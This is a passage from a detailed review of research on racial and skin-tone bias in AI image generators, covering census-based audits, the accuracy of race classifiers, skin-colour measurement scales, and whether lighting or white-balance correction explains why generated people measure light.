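With 100 images per prompt, sampling error alone would give even a perfect generator a TVD of about 0.06 for a population as mixed as that of the US. All three models score far above that.

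The TVD measures the size of an error but not its direction, so a high score does not imply a strong white default. Stable Diffusion 3.5 is the furthest of the three models from the census, but it underrepresents white people. It produced too many Asian people for many prompts, including "a CEO" and "an actor", and too few for "a nail technician". Mucher and colleagues point out that its mix is closer to the world's population than to that of the US. Flux and Imagen are closer to the census, but both overrepresent white people.

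### Baltimore, Charles and Kim

Imagen rarely depicted Black people, even when the prompt suggested that the person might be Black. Only 172 of its 15,000 images (1.1%) were labelled "Black", although the places and surnames were deliberately chosen to include some with large Black populations. Whenever the census put the Black share above 5%, Imagen's share was lower, and the gaps were largest for places and surnames where the census share was over 40%. For "A person from Baltimore", Imagen returned far more white people than the census would suggest, and far more than the other two models did.

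Surnames gave much more uneven results. In both Flux and Imagen, the TVD varied about twice as much between surnames as between places. All three models came within 0.1 of the census for "Schmidt", "Chen" and "Kim", but they produced too few Black people for "Charles" and other surnames that are relatively common among Black Americans.

A likely reason is that "Kim" and "Chen" suggest a national origin, which is close to naming a group. Many Black and many white Americans have the surname Charles, so it makes one group more likely but doesn't determine it, and the models seem to fall back on their default. "Charles" is also a common first name, which may add other associations. Nobody has tested either explanation.

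A good match with the census can also be misleading. For "software developer", the prompt that had produced 99% white people in 2022, all three models came fairly close to the real workforce. But few software developers are Black or Hispanic, so a generator that rarely draws Black or Hispanic people in any job would look accurate for this one. Imagen matched the Black share best in jobs where that share was low, which is consistent with this explanation.

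Mucher and colleagues left out an important baseline, a prompt with no clue. Their figures therefore measure how far each model's output is from the census, but not how far a clue moved it from the model's default. A few hundred images of "a person" in the same ID-photo style would fill this gap. The team's online tool, University of Virginia's *Audit Image Generators for Racial and Skin Tone Bias*, already runs the full 15,000-image audit on any model hosted by Replicate, a paid service for running AI models.

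### Skin and faces within a racial group

Two generators that produce the same number of Black people can still give them very different skin tones. Mucher and colleagues measured skin lightness as L*, which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white. Among people labelled Black, the average was 31.5 in Stable Diffusion 3.5, 48.0 in Flux and 50.1 in Imagen. Imagen generated few Black people and gave them comparatively light skin. Its Asian and Hispanic people also had lighter skin than those of the other two models.

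The type of clue in the prompt also affected skin tone, most visibly in Flux, where Black people had lighter skin when the prompt named a job than when it named a place or surname. The team found no statistically significant relationship between pay and skin lightness.

They also tested whether the faces within a group looked alike. Software converted each face into a list of numbers, and the team scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the closest match. They subtracted the average similarity between groups from the average similarity within a group. A positive result means members of the group resemble one another more than they resemble members of other groups.

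Faces of Black people had the highest within-group similarity in all three models. In Flux, which otherwise had the most varied faces, the difference was 0.110. In Imagen, faces with an L* below 40 had an average similarity of 0.405, against 0.183 for faces with an L* between 40 and 55. That comparison is shaky because Imagen produced only 40 faces that dark. If most of them came from a few prompts, that would partly explain why they look alike.

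Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced the widest range of skin tones but also the most repetitive faces. Its images of a person from Oakland and a person from Queens included a pair with a similarity of 0.838. A racially mixed set of images can therefore show almost the same few people many times, and counting racial labels would not reveal this.

### High and low income

In *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) kept the job constant and changed the person's family income. They asked three commercial generators for ID portraits of people in 210 occupations, adding either "from a high income family" or "from a low income family" to the prompt. After removing failed images, they had 2,515 portraits. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to rate the skin tone in each one on the Monk scale, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). In a test on photographs of real people, its ratings were off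 by 0.93 steps on average, a smaller error than the average human volunteer's.

| Portraits with skin in the lighter half of the scale | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT-5 Image mini | Grok 2 Image | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 100% | 97.9% | 91.4% | 96.4% |
| Low income | 83.7% | 59.7% | 65.0% | 69.4% |

The average low-income portrait was darker by 1.6 steps in OpenAI's model, 1.5 in Google's and 0.8 in xAI's Grok, which are large shifts for a single word. Most portraits in every cell of the table still had lighter skin, so a low income weakened the preference for lighter skin without reversing it. The 69.4% figure is not the share of portraits showing white people, because the lighter half of the Monk scale includes medium tones.

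Maurya and colleagues did not include a prompt that left out income, so we can't tell whether "high income" lightened the skin, "low income" darkened it, or both. Gemini's share for high incomes was 100%, so it could not have been any higher.

They also tried a stricter prompt that asked for a neutral expression, a plain background and no makeup. The gap between high and low incomes in the share of portraits with lighter skin shrank from 33 points to 21. They describe this as a modest reduction in bias, though the change on the full ten-step scale could be due to chance. The smaller gap is also a questionable improvement, because it came almost entirely from showing fewer low-income people with dark skin. The share of low-income portraits with lighter skin rose from 63.0% to 75.9%.

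Job titles had a separate effect on skin tone. Portraits for the ten occupations with the lightest average skin tone, which included pharmacists and data scientists, averaged 3.36 on the Monk scale. Those for the ten darkest, which included herdsmen and auto rickshaw drivers, averaged 5.25. This gap of 1.89 steps overstates the effect. Each occupation had only about 12 portraits, and skin tone varied enough among them that picking the ten lightest and ten darkest of 210 occupations would produce a gap of about 1.2 steps even if the job made no difference. Some of the titles in the darkest group also imply a region. Auto rickshaws are common in South Asia, so darker skin in those portraits may reasonably reflect the location rather than the work.

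### Stigmatized identities

If a low income in the prompt darkens the skin in the images, any unfavourable description may do the same. Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025) provide data to check this in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*. They generated 50 images of each of 93 stigmatized identities with three versions of Stable Diffusion. The identities came from a list used in psychology and included illnesses, disabilities, religions, drug use and poverty. Unlike the income study, theirs included a plain prompt for "a person" in the same style.

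| Average skin lightness (L*) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain "person" | 66.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| All 93 identities | 66.6 | 59.5 | 57.4 |
| "Working class or poor" | 61.2 | 52.9 | 38.1 |

Wilson and colleagues emphasise that people with stigmatized identities became 13.5% darker between version 1.5 and XL, and conclude that newer models link stigma more strongly to dark skin. But images from the plain prompt darkened by almost as much, which weakens that conclusion. Seven of the 93 identities also name an ethnic group, such as "Black/African American". Without those seven, the average for XL is 58.1, almost the same as for the plain prompt. In XL, people with disabilities and people without a high school education were lighter than the person in the plain prompt's images.

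Poverty is the exception. In XL, "working class or poor" lowered the average by about 20 points compared with the plain prompt, and the gap was much smaller in the older versions. This result comes from one phrase and 50 images per model, but it agrees with what Bianchi and colleagues saw in 2022 and with the income study on newer commercial products. People in manual or service industries averaged 59.6 in XL, slightly lighter than the plain person, so the association seems to be more with being poor than with doing low-paid work.

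The people generated for the plain prompt also became darker and more similar in skin tone in XL. The average colour difference fell from 8.0 in version 1.5 to 4.8 in XL, and viewers find skin tones very similar when the difference is below about 5. Users preferred XL's images to those of earlier versions, even though the default skin tones varied less.

### What stays fixed and what moves

The rarity of Black people is the part of the pattern that changes least with the prompt, at least in some commercial models. Their share of the images barely changed with the make-up of the profession in DALL-E 2, or when the prompt named Baltimore in Imagen 4 Fast. The preference for lighter skin changes more. In the products that Maurya and colleagues tested, it remained when the prompt specified a low income, but the share of lighter-skinned people fell by more than a quarter.

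In Stable Diffusion, the rest of the prompt can shift the white default. The job named in the prompt changed the white share of Gupta and Brown's images by up to 22 points, and mentioning poverty changed skin tone far more than most other descriptions did. Version 3.5 doesn't fit a white default under the census prompts, so the pattern isn't inevitable in image generators.

Words that carry no real information about race also cause these shifts. *BiasIG* (2026) compared eight models and found that they disproportionately linked white people with advantageous concepts and marginalized groups with disadvantageous ones. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found that emotion words change who appears. A generator that moves away from its default is therefore not necessarily more accurate. When Bianchi and colleagues asked for images of cooks and chefs, most of the cooks were non-white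 and most of the chefs were white. In the US, cooks are more likely than chefs to be white, but chefs earn nearly twice as much.

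## How reliable the automated race labels are

Most of the racial counts so far come from software, and the 96.4% white share in Gemini and GPT Image 1.5 comes from DeepFace alone. Balestri ran it with RetinaFace, which finds the face in each picture, and reports no human check of the race labels. His figure therefore depends on how often DeepFace labels a face "white" when a viewer would not.

### How a race classifier works

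A race classifier learns from photographs that people have sorted into categories. It gives a new face a score for each category, and the highest-scoring category becomes the label. The scores add up to 100%, and there is usually no "unsure" option. With six categories, a face can be labelled "white" on a score of 17% if each of the other five scores slightly less.

*Race and Ethnicity Prediction in Keras* (2019), by DeepFace's developer, explains how DeepFace's race model was built from VGG-Face, an existing network for recognising individuals. The developer kept the early layers that detect general facial patterns and retrained the last seven on photographs from FairFace. The developer also merged FairFace's two Asian categories, which left six: Asian, Black, Indian, Latino, Middle Eastern and white. The model correctly labelled 68% of FairFace's test photographs.

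Balestri's results have no "Indian" row, and the other five categories account for all 3,200 faces. Either DeepFace labelled no faces Indian, or Balestri included the ones it did among the six faces he reported as Asian.

FairFace is both a photo collection and a classifier trained on it. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) had three online workers label each face and kept any label that at least two chose. If all three differed, the researchers asked three more workers and discarded the face if those disagreed too. This makes the labels cleaner but removes some of the most ambiguous faces, so FairFace's classifier and DeepFace had less chance to learn from them.

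A general vision-language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, uses the categories in the researcher's prompt. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher and colleagues told it to reply with exactly one of their five labels and nothing else. This is still a forced choice, but the model can answer "other", which DeepFace cannot.

### Published accuracy

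Riccio and Oliver (2022), in *Racial Bias in the Beautyverse*, tested DeepFace on 5,000 FairFace photographs from each of the seven groups. Kärkkäinen and Joo tested their own classifier on photographs from tweets, news outlets and searches for protests, all from outside their collection.

| Category | DeepFace, on FairFace photographs | FairFace classifier, on outside photographs |
|---|---|---|
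| White | 69.3% | 92.8% |
| Black | 80.0% | 81.5% |
| Asian | 78.2% | 88.3% |
| Middle Eastern | 39.5% | 74.2% |
| Indian | between 39.5% and 69.3% | 61.1% |
| Latino | between 39.5% and 69.3% | 24.7% |

The two columns come from different photographs, so they don't allow a fair comparison of the classifiers. DeepFace is probably less accurate than its column suggests. Riccio and Oliver used 35,000 photographs, but FairFace's test portion contains only about 11,000, so most of theirs must have come from the portion that DeepFace's developer used to train it.

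DeepFace failed to label almost a third of the white people as "white". These misses make the measured white share too low, whereas an error that made it too high would undermine Balestri's result.

Accuracy on photographs may not carry over to generated faces, so the most relevant test is in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, by Mengting Wei and colleagues. They generated 40,000 faces with eight open models, using prompts that named a race, a gender and an age group, and treated the race in the prompt as the correct label. They also used 739 photographs from the Chicago Face Database, a set of research portraits.

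| Share of race labels that were correct | DeepFace | FairFace classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, five races | 70.0% | 86.6% |
| Photographs, Indian and Latino merged | 79.7% | 90.0% |
| Generated faces, five races | 75.8% | 78.9% |
| Generated faces, Indian and Latino merged | 80.2% | 87.9% |

DeepFace did worse than FairFace every time, though the gap was only three points in the five-race test on generated faces. The generators may have caused some of the errors on generated faces. If the prompt was for a Latino man and the generator drew someone any viewer would call white, the test counted the label "white" as a mistake.

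Wei and colleagues also tested FairFace on faces showing different emotions. It labelled at most 2% of the Asian faces "white", but it recognised only 70% to 80% of the white faces, so it probably undercounted white people in these images.

### How far human viewers agree

The same team showed 19 people 300 generated faces, 50 for each of six races, and asked for their first impression of each face's race. The raters chose the race named in the prompt for 97% of Black faces, 96% of Asian faces and 89% of white faces. They often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. They labelled Middle Eastern faces "Indian" more often than "Middle Eastern", and Latino faces "Middle Eastern" almost as often as "Latino".

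FairFace has a similar difficulty. Wei and colleagues measured how far apart the groups were in its internal representation, dividing the distance between two groups' centres by the typical spread within them. White, Black and Asian faces were 6 to 7 spreads apart, while Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces were less than half a spread apart. They conclude that no classifier could reliably separate those last three groups by appearance. That conclusion is too strong for a study of 19 volunteers and one network, but the small distances are a good reason to distrust Balestri's separate counts of Latino and Middle Eastern faces.

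Mucher and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Adjusting for chance matters a lot when one label dominates. Suppose two people each label 96 of 100 faces "white" without looking at the pictures. They would agree on about 92% of the faces (0.96² + 0.04²), but their kappa would be about 0. So 92% agreement with Balestri's labels would not, by itself, show that the labels are better than chance.

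Two members of Mucher's team labelled 300 images drawn at random from their audit. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.786 between the two people and averaged 0.715 between each of them and Gemini. If chance agreement was 35%, for example, the two people agreed on about 86% of the images and matched Gemini on about 81%. On average, Gemini agreed with each person nearly as well as they agreed with each other. Kappa can't show whether all three shared a bias, and two colleagues are a narrow sample of viewers.

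For the Hispanic category, a three-rater version of kappa was only 0.463. In 59% of the disagreements about who looked Hispanic, the competing label was "white". Mucher and colleagues found that Gemini tended to choose "Hispanic" for faces that the human raters called white. Their measurement may therefore slightly understate the surplus of white people in Imagen's images.

### Correcting the white share

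Let *s* be the true white share, meaning the share of faces that a panel of viewers would call white. Let *t* be the share of those faces that the classifier labels "white", and *f* the share of all other faces that it also labels "white". The observed share includes both kinds of "white" label, so it equals *s* × *t* + (1 − *s*) × *f*. Solving for *s* gives the correction:

true share = (observed share − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

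Applied to the observed 96.4%, it gives:

| Other faces labelled "white" (*f*) | True share if *t* = 100% | True share if *t* = 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.4% | 99.4% |
| 30% | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 92.8% | 98.7% |
| 80% | 82.0% | 96.5% |
| 90% | 64.0% | 91.4% |

If DeepFace mislabels just 3% of white faces, that cancels out the effect of labelling 80% of all other faces "white", because the sample contains far more white faces.

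In the test on 40,000 generated faces, DeepFace got 24.2% of the labels wrong, and four fifths of the faces were not white. Even if every error was a non-white face labelled "white", *f* would be 24.2 / 80, or about 30%. The true share in Balestri's images would then be at least 94.9%.

That ceiling applies to an equal mix of Black, Asian, Indian and Latino faces, but Gemini and GPT might mostly draw people from the groups that DeepFace labels least accurately. Its lowest accuracy on photographs was 39.5%, for Middle Eastern faces, so it labelled at most 60.5% of any non-white group "white". Setting *f* to 60.5% still gives a true white share of about 91%.

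The formula doesn't work with DeepFace's accuracy on white faces in photographs. Setting *t* to 69.3% and *f* to 30% gives a true share of 169%, which is impossible. The observed share always lies between *t* and *f*, so DeepFace must have labelled at least 96.4% of either the white faces or the other faces in these images "white". It is much more likely to have done so for the white faces, because it labelled about 41% of the people in Gupta and Brown's Stable Diffusion images something other than white.

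Still, the impossible result means that DeepFace treats these portraits differently from ordinary photographs. This may be because they are sharper and better lit, but their retouched look could also matter. Riccio and Oliver applied eight popular Instagram beauty filters to FairFace photographs and ran DeepFace again. Its accuracy rose from 69.3% to 74.6% for white faces and fell for every other group, mostly because it labelled more of those people "white". The average "white" score of Middle Eastern faces rose from 27.7 to 35.4 out of 100. Riccio and Oliver could not tell how much of this came from the filters changing people's features and how much from the classifier. Alvero and colleagues' human raters found generated faces much more attractive than photographs, so DeepFace may also label more non-white faces "white" in Gemini and GPT portraits. A modest effect would not change the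 conclusion, since raising *f* to 65% still leaves a true share of about 90%.

### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that viewers would agree on who is white and that DeepFace makes errors on Balestri's generated faces about as often as on the test faces. Both assumptions fail if a generator keeps drawing the same kind of ambiguous face.

Suppose 800 of Gemini's 1,600 people look as if they could be white, Latino or Middle Eastern, and DeepFace scores each of them 40% white, 35% Latino and 25% Middle Eastern. It would label all 800 "white", because that is the highest score. The errors wouldn't average out, because the same kind of face would get the same label every time. If viewers called only half of the 800 white, Gemini's white share would fall from 95.9% to about 71%. White people would still be a clear majority, but the default to white would be much weaker than the published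 figure suggests.

Balestri reports only the highest-scoring label for each face, so his counts can't rule this out. Anyone with his public images could run DeepFace again and keep all six scores, which would show how many of the "white" labels were close calls. Asking a panel of viewers would be better. If they judged all 300 faces in a random sample of those labelled "white" to be white, the rate of false labels would very probably be below 1%, and the true white share would be above 95%.

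### Whether an invented face can have a race

Some readers will object that a generated face belongs to nobody, so no label for it can be right or wrong. The categories are also somewhat arbitrary. Kärkkäinen and Joo began with the US Census list, added divisions such as Middle Eastern, and dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few photographs of them. DeepFace took its categories from that list, so it has to label a face that looks Native American as something else. Mucher and colleagues point out that "Hispanic" refers to linguistic origin and can apply to people of any appearance.

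The counts measure what viewers are shown. People form an impression of someone's race from a portrait whether or not that person exists, just as they do with a character in a painting. Balestri therefore treats his labels as perceived race and describes the classifiers as "diagnostic instruments". Wei and colleagues use racial categories as a measuring tool and don't claim that they are natural kinds.

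This reply works well for categories on which viewers agree. "Almost none of these people look Black" is a claim about the pictures that another group of viewers can check. The reply is much weaker for distinguishing white from Latino people, where even two members of the same research team often disagreed. It also treats human judgment as the standard, so DeepFace's labels are useful only as predictions of what people would say. Someone who looks Latino to a viewer in the US may well look white to a viewer in Brazil, so the same 3,200 images could have a different white share in each country.

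## Skin colour measurement and the lighting explanation

The lighting in a generated image could mislead both viewers and classifiers about a person's race. According to the lighting explanation, generators draw people of varied races, but bright exposure, colour grading or makeup makes many of them look or measure lighter than they would in plain daylight. If that is right, correcting the light should reveal a more racially mixed group.

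The correction is difficult because a pixel combines two things:

pixel colour ≈ light falling on the skin × share of that light the skin reflects

Albedo is the share of light that skin reflects. Brown skin in bright light and pale skin in dim light can produce the same pixel colour. Schneider, Menezes and colleagues (2026) explain in *True to Tone?* that ordinary colour sampling often wrongly treats dark skin as lighter skin in shadow. A researcher can in principle check a photograph by measuring the person's skin, but a generated person has no real albedo, so the best available standard is the skin tone that viewers would infer from the picture.

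To explain the "default white" pattern, lighting would have to change the race labels as well as the measured skin colour. Brightening a picture of a Black man doesn't necessarily make him look white, because viewers and classifiers also respond to the shape of his face.

### CIELAB and the skin tone scales

Image files usually store a colour as red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, but equal steps in those values don't look equally large. The International Commission on Illumination introduced CIELAB in 1976 to match human perception better. Its L* axis is the lightness measure from the audits above, a* runs from green to red, and b* runs from blue to yellow. Skin has positive a* and b* values. The simplest measure of how different two colours look is the straight-line distance between them:

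ΔE = √(ΔL*² + Δa*² + Δb*²)

A later formula, CIEDE2000, adjusts this distance where it matches perception poorly.

The best measurements of real people's skin colour come from a sensor that touches the skin and supplies its own light. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) used one on 1,747 volunteers and found L* values from about 30 to 70. They also asked the volunteers to rate their own skin, which let them check two popular scales.

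The Fitzpatrick scale, which comes from dermatology, sorts people into six types, from I (palest) to VI (darkest), by how their skin reacts to the sun. Because it describes a reaction, anyone matching pixels to it has to choose six reference colours. The scale also separates light skin more finely than dark skin. In Cook and colleagues' data, a model based on measured skin colour and race explained only 30% of the variation in Fitzpatrick answers. A similar model that also accounted for the test site and the background behind the colours explained 57% of the variation in Monk scale answers.

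PERLA is a palette of 11 colours from a survey project on race in Latin America. Balestri numbers it so that 11 is the lightest.

The ten-tone Monk scale, by the sociologist Ellis Monk, covers dark skin better than Fitzpatrick does, but its lighter tones are unevenly spaced in lightness and match measured skin poorly. The published colours for tones 1 to 10 have L* values of about 94, 92, 93, 88, 78, 55, 42, 31, 21 and 15. Tones 1 to 3 are almost equally light and differ mainly in how yellow they are, while tones 5 and 6 are 23 units apart. The first five tones are lighter than the lightest skin that Cook and colleagues measured. Volunteers who chose one of those five for themselves picked a colour more than 15 ΔE units from their measured skin on average.

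This makes it risky to assign a Monk tone by finding the nearest reference colour. Skin with an L* of 68 is pale by Cook and colleagues' measurements, but its lightness is closest to tone 5, halfway along the scale. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), a Google study, advises against this method. The researchers tried it on photographs of 19 people whose tones Monk himself had assigned. The nearest colour often gave the wrong tone, even when the researchers cropped a clean patch of skin by hand. They averaged raw red, green and blue values without correcting for the light. Balestri's method is more careful, so it may do better, but it relies on the same kind of match.

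### How Balestri corrected and measured the colours

Balestri first adjusts the contrast of each image using contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation. This method divides the image into tiles and spreads out the lightness values within each one, up to a limit that prevents extreme results. Because equalisation can exaggerate texture, he blends the result half and half with the original. Equalisation also tends to pull a tile's average lightness towards the middle of the scale, so a dark face that fills several tiles may come out lighter, and a very pale one darker. If equalisation moved a face from L* 35 to L* 45, its lightness after blending would be L* 40.

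Balestri then corrects the white balance. He cuts out the face, takes the brightest background pixels as a sample of what white looks like in that scene, and rescales red, green and blue across the whole image. Many automatic methods rely on the colours in a picture averaging out to grey, which they don't when a face fills most of the frame.

Next, the software uses a map of 468 points on the face to select the skin, excluding the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips, and extends the selection upwards to include the forehead. It sorts the selected pixels into four clusters of similar colour. Starting with the largest, it adds clusters until it has at least 36% of the pixels, and takes their weighted average as the person's skin colour. The two largest clusters always contain at least half the pixels, so the result comes from one or two clusters and can ignore most of the face. If a lamp lights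 one side of the face, the larger side may determine the result.

Finally, the software finds the nearest reference colour on each of the three scales. Balestri describes the distance formula as Euclidean in one passage and as CIEDE2000 in another. The two formulas would give the same result for most faces but could give different results for a face about midway between two tones.

### What white balance does to skin

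Suppose the brightest background pixels are cream, with red, green and blue values of (255, 240, 210), and the skin is (200, 150, 120). To turn the background pure white, the software multiplies each channel by 255 and divides it by the background's value:

- red: 200 × 255 / 255 = 200
- green: 150 × 255 / 240 ≈ 159
- blue: 120 × 255 / 210 ≈ 146

The skin becomes (200, 159, 146). Its L* rises from 66 to 69 and its b* falls from 23 to 13, so it gets a little lighter and much less yellow. The nearest Monk colour changes from tone 6 to tone 5.

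The effect is larger on the individual typology angle (ITA), a measure of skin tone that *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) describes as common in fairness research:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*)

Here the angle rises from 35° to 56°, which moves the skin from "intermediate" past "light" to "very light" on the usual cut-offs. Balestri didn't use this measure, but the change shows how much a skin tone result can depend on yellowness.

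Removing a yellow cast can also move a pale face by three Monk tones without making it lighter. Skin with an L* of 83, an a* of 7 and a b* of 20 is closest to tone 5, but if b* falls to 9 and nothing else changes, the closest tone is 2.

The correction is right only if the lighting made the background look cream. Warm lamps shining on a white wall would also tint the face, and that tint should be removed. But if the wall itself was cream and the daylight neutral, there was no tint to remove, and the correction makes the person measure as lighter and pinker than they appear. Image generators often use beige backdrops and golden light for style, so this second case may be common. The method can also miss a real tint, for instance when a warm lamp lights the face in front of a grey studio backdrop.

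Balestri doesn't specify how bright the corrected background should be, so the example assumes pure white. If the software instead kept the background's average brightness of 235, the skin would become (184, 147, 134), with an L* of 64, slightly darker than before the correction. Balestri says that warm lighting makes raw measurements too dark, which suggests that his version lightens skin, but confirming this would require his code.

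### Light skin in GPT, medium skin in Gemini

| Prompt (each followed by "photorealistic") | Mean Monk tone: GPT | Mean Monk tone: Gemini | Fitzpatrick I–II: GPT | Fitzpatrick I–II: Gemini | Fitzpatrick V–VI: GPT | Fitzpatrick V–VI: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 3.50 | 4.16 | 89% | 69% | 0% | 1% |
| "a person" | 3.52 | 5.14 | 94% | 28% | 0% | 0.5% |
| "an individual" | 3.85 | 4.46 | 90% | 51% | 0% | 6% |
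| "someone" | 3.42 | 4.49 | 93% | 69% | 0% | 0.5% |

On the PERLA scale, the people in Gemini's images also have darker skin than those in GPT's for every prompt. For "a person", the averages are 7.82 for Gemini and 8.90 for GPT.

Balestri concludes that the generated people are "heavily concentrated in the lightest clinical and perceptual categories". This fits GPT's images, in which about 92% of people were Fitzpatrick type I or II. It fits Gemini's much less well, since about 55% of people were type I or II, 30% were type III, and 15% were type IV or darker. Type III was the most common in Gemini's images for the prompt "a person".

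DeepFace nevertheless labelled about 96% of Gemini's people white. For the prompt "a person", about 286 of Gemini's 400 images showed someone with skin of type III or darker. DeepFace gave only 65 of Gemini's faces a label other than white across all four prompts, so it must have labelled at least 221 of these darker-skinned people white.

*A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026) measured 45 people from a mostly Mediterranean and Caucasian population, and most had skin tones between 3 and 6 on the Monk scale. Gemini's averages of 4.16 to 5.14 are within that range. "White" and "very light-skinned" are therefore separate findings, and only the first applies to both products.

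The mean also doesn't show how the tones are spread. GPT's Monk tones for "a human being" have a mean of 3.50 and a standard deviation of 1.51, nearly the same as an even split between tone 2 and tone 5 would give (3.5 and 1.5). The real distribution may be different, but if it is close to that split, few people in GPT's images have a tone near the mean. Some of the difference between the two groups could come from yellowness, which the white balance step changes.

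The scales can also give different results for which prompt produces lighter skin. In Gemini's images, "an individual" and "someone" have almost the same average Monk tone, but the share of people in types I and II is 51% for one and 69% for the other.

DeepFace labelled 38 of the people in GPT's images Black, but only four of GPT's 1,600 images fell into Fitzpatrick type IV or darker. Balestri's method must therefore have placed at least 34 of the 38 in types I to III. GPT may have drawn Black people with light skin, or DeepFace may have mislabelled lighter-skinned people as Black. The contrast and white balance steps may also have lightened dark skin, in which case the absence of types V and VI from GPT's output would be partly an artefact of the measurement. Comparing the 38 images before and after correction would help to decide between these explanations.

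Gemini's results show the reverse mismatch. It returned about 33 people in types V and VI, but DeepFace labelled none of them Black. Some may have been Latino or Middle Eastern people with dark skin, and others may have been in deep shadow.

### Makeup

Balestri reports that women's skin measured darker than men's. After inspecting the images, he suggests that makeup may be part of the reason, because the generated women often wore blush and warm contouring on their cheeks. His mask excludes the lips and eyes but includes the cheeks, so this makeup affects the measured colour.

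The averages for each prompt don't support a large effect from makeup. GPT drew mostly women for "someone" and almost none for "a human being", but the average Monk tone was only slightly lighter for "someone" (3.42 against 3.50). Gemini drew almost only women for both "a person" and "someone", so something other than gender must explain the gap between their average tones of 5.14 and 4.49. Makeup could still affect comparisons between women and men within one prompt, but Balestri doesn't tabulate skin tone that way.

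If blush makes women measure darker, it makes the skew toward light skin look smaller than it is. Only cosmetics that lighten skin, such as pale foundation, could contribute to the skew, and he doesn't describe seeing any.

### Whether Balestri ruled out lighting

Balestri infers that the default white pattern is "not an artifact of lighting or stylistic rendering alone". The word "alone" makes this a modest claim. It is probably true, but his measurements support it less directly than he implies.

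He says that comparing skin tones before and after correction shows why correction is needed, because warm grading makes skin measure too dark and hides part of the skew towards light skin. But he gives no figures for the uncorrected images, so readers can't see how far the correction moved the results, or whether it moved GPT's more than Gemini's.

If removing a warm cast makes people measure lighter, the cast can't be why they looked light in the first place, which counts against one version of the lighting explanation. Bright exposure is a better candidate. The white balance step doesn't remove it, because scaling the background up to pure white can only keep a face as bright as it was or make it brighter.

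GPT's results show some sign of bright exposure. An average Monk tone near 3.5 requires many faces whose closest match is tone 1, 2 or 3, and those reference colours are more than 20 L* units lighter than any skin that Cook and colleagues measured. This doesn't prove that GPT's exposure is unusual, because ordinary photographs can also show faces brighter than a contact sensor would measure them. But it does mean that we can't treat GPT's Monk tones as measurements of real skin's albedo.

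OpenAI's models may also produce overly warm images. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) found that images from the earlier GPT-4o generator tended towards yellow, orange and warm lighting unless the prompt specified otherwise. If GPT Image 1.5 has the same tendency, the white balance step would have removed more warmth from its images, and its pale results would depend more on that step being right.

Balestri describes detecting faces "following normalization", but it isn't clear whether DeepFace assigned race labels using the corrected images or the originals. If it used the corrected ones, any overcorrection could have affected the race counts as well as the skin tones. Running DeepFace on both versions of the 3,200 images would show how many labels change.

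Specifying the lighting in the prompt avoids some of these problems. Wilson and colleagues added "neutral background, daylight" to every prompt. But a generator may not follow such instructions equally well for everyone it depicts. Mucher and colleagues used ID-photo prompts and still list lighting and shadows as possible sources of error in their skin measurements.

### How well people see past the lighting

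Human viewers seem much less sensitive to exposure than pixel measurements are. In a second study, Cook and colleagues showed people photographs of eight volunteers, who had each been photographed with three cameras on the same day. The faces from one camera were, on average, 21.7 L* units darker than those from another. One Monk tone corresponded to about 8.5 L* units of measured skin lightness in this study, so the pixel difference alone would predict ratings about two and a half tones darker, but viewers rated those faces only 0.3 tones darker.

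Google's study of the Monk scale likewise found that trained annotators could learn to ignore lighting differences. However, *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) attributed noise in skin tone ratings more to lighting and camera sensors than to the raters' inexperience.

In Cook and colleagues' study, viewers rated white volunteers about two Monk tones lighter than Black volunteers with the same measured skin lightness. This held for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white viewers. If perceived race changes how light skin looks, people may also see a generated face they take to be white as lighter than its pixels are. Human ratings of skin tone solve much of the exposure problem, but they can't serve as an independent check on race.

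The camera result suggests that the brightness of the pictures would not lead a panel of viewers to mistake a whole population of dark-skinned people for light-skinned ones. DeepFace might still make that mistake, since software can respond to pixels in ways that people don't.

### Changing the light on the same face

Relighting generated faces would directly test whether lighting explains why DeepFace labels them white. A researcher would render a face under dim, bright, warm and cool light while keeping its shape fixed. If DeepFace still labelled the face white, lighting could not explain the label. If the label often changed, the share of faces labelled white would depend on the generator's style. The test should also include photographs of people whom viewers agree are not white, edited to match the bright, polished look of generated portraits. The closest result so far comes from Riccio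 and Oliver's test of beauty filters, but those filters changed people's features as well as their colouring.

Schneider and colleagues also varied the light, but to test how accurately skin colour can be measured. They took skin colours from 827 portraits in the Chicago Face Database, applied them to a virtual human, and rendered it under three lighting set-ups. They then measured the skin colours in four ways, two of which used TRUST, which estimates the light from the whole scene before estimating the albedo. Across 19,848 renders, colour errors were consistently larger for darker skin. Because they put every skin colour on the same face and didn't ask anyone to label its race, the experiment can't test whether lighting explains the white labels. It does show that errors in handling light can affect some people more than others.

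They also cite a 2025 study of a face generator built for relighting. The generator had trouble keeping dark skin dark as the light changed and tended to produce a lighter albedo. In a system like that, changing the light also changes the person's skin colour, so the effect of lighting is hard to separate from who the model draws.

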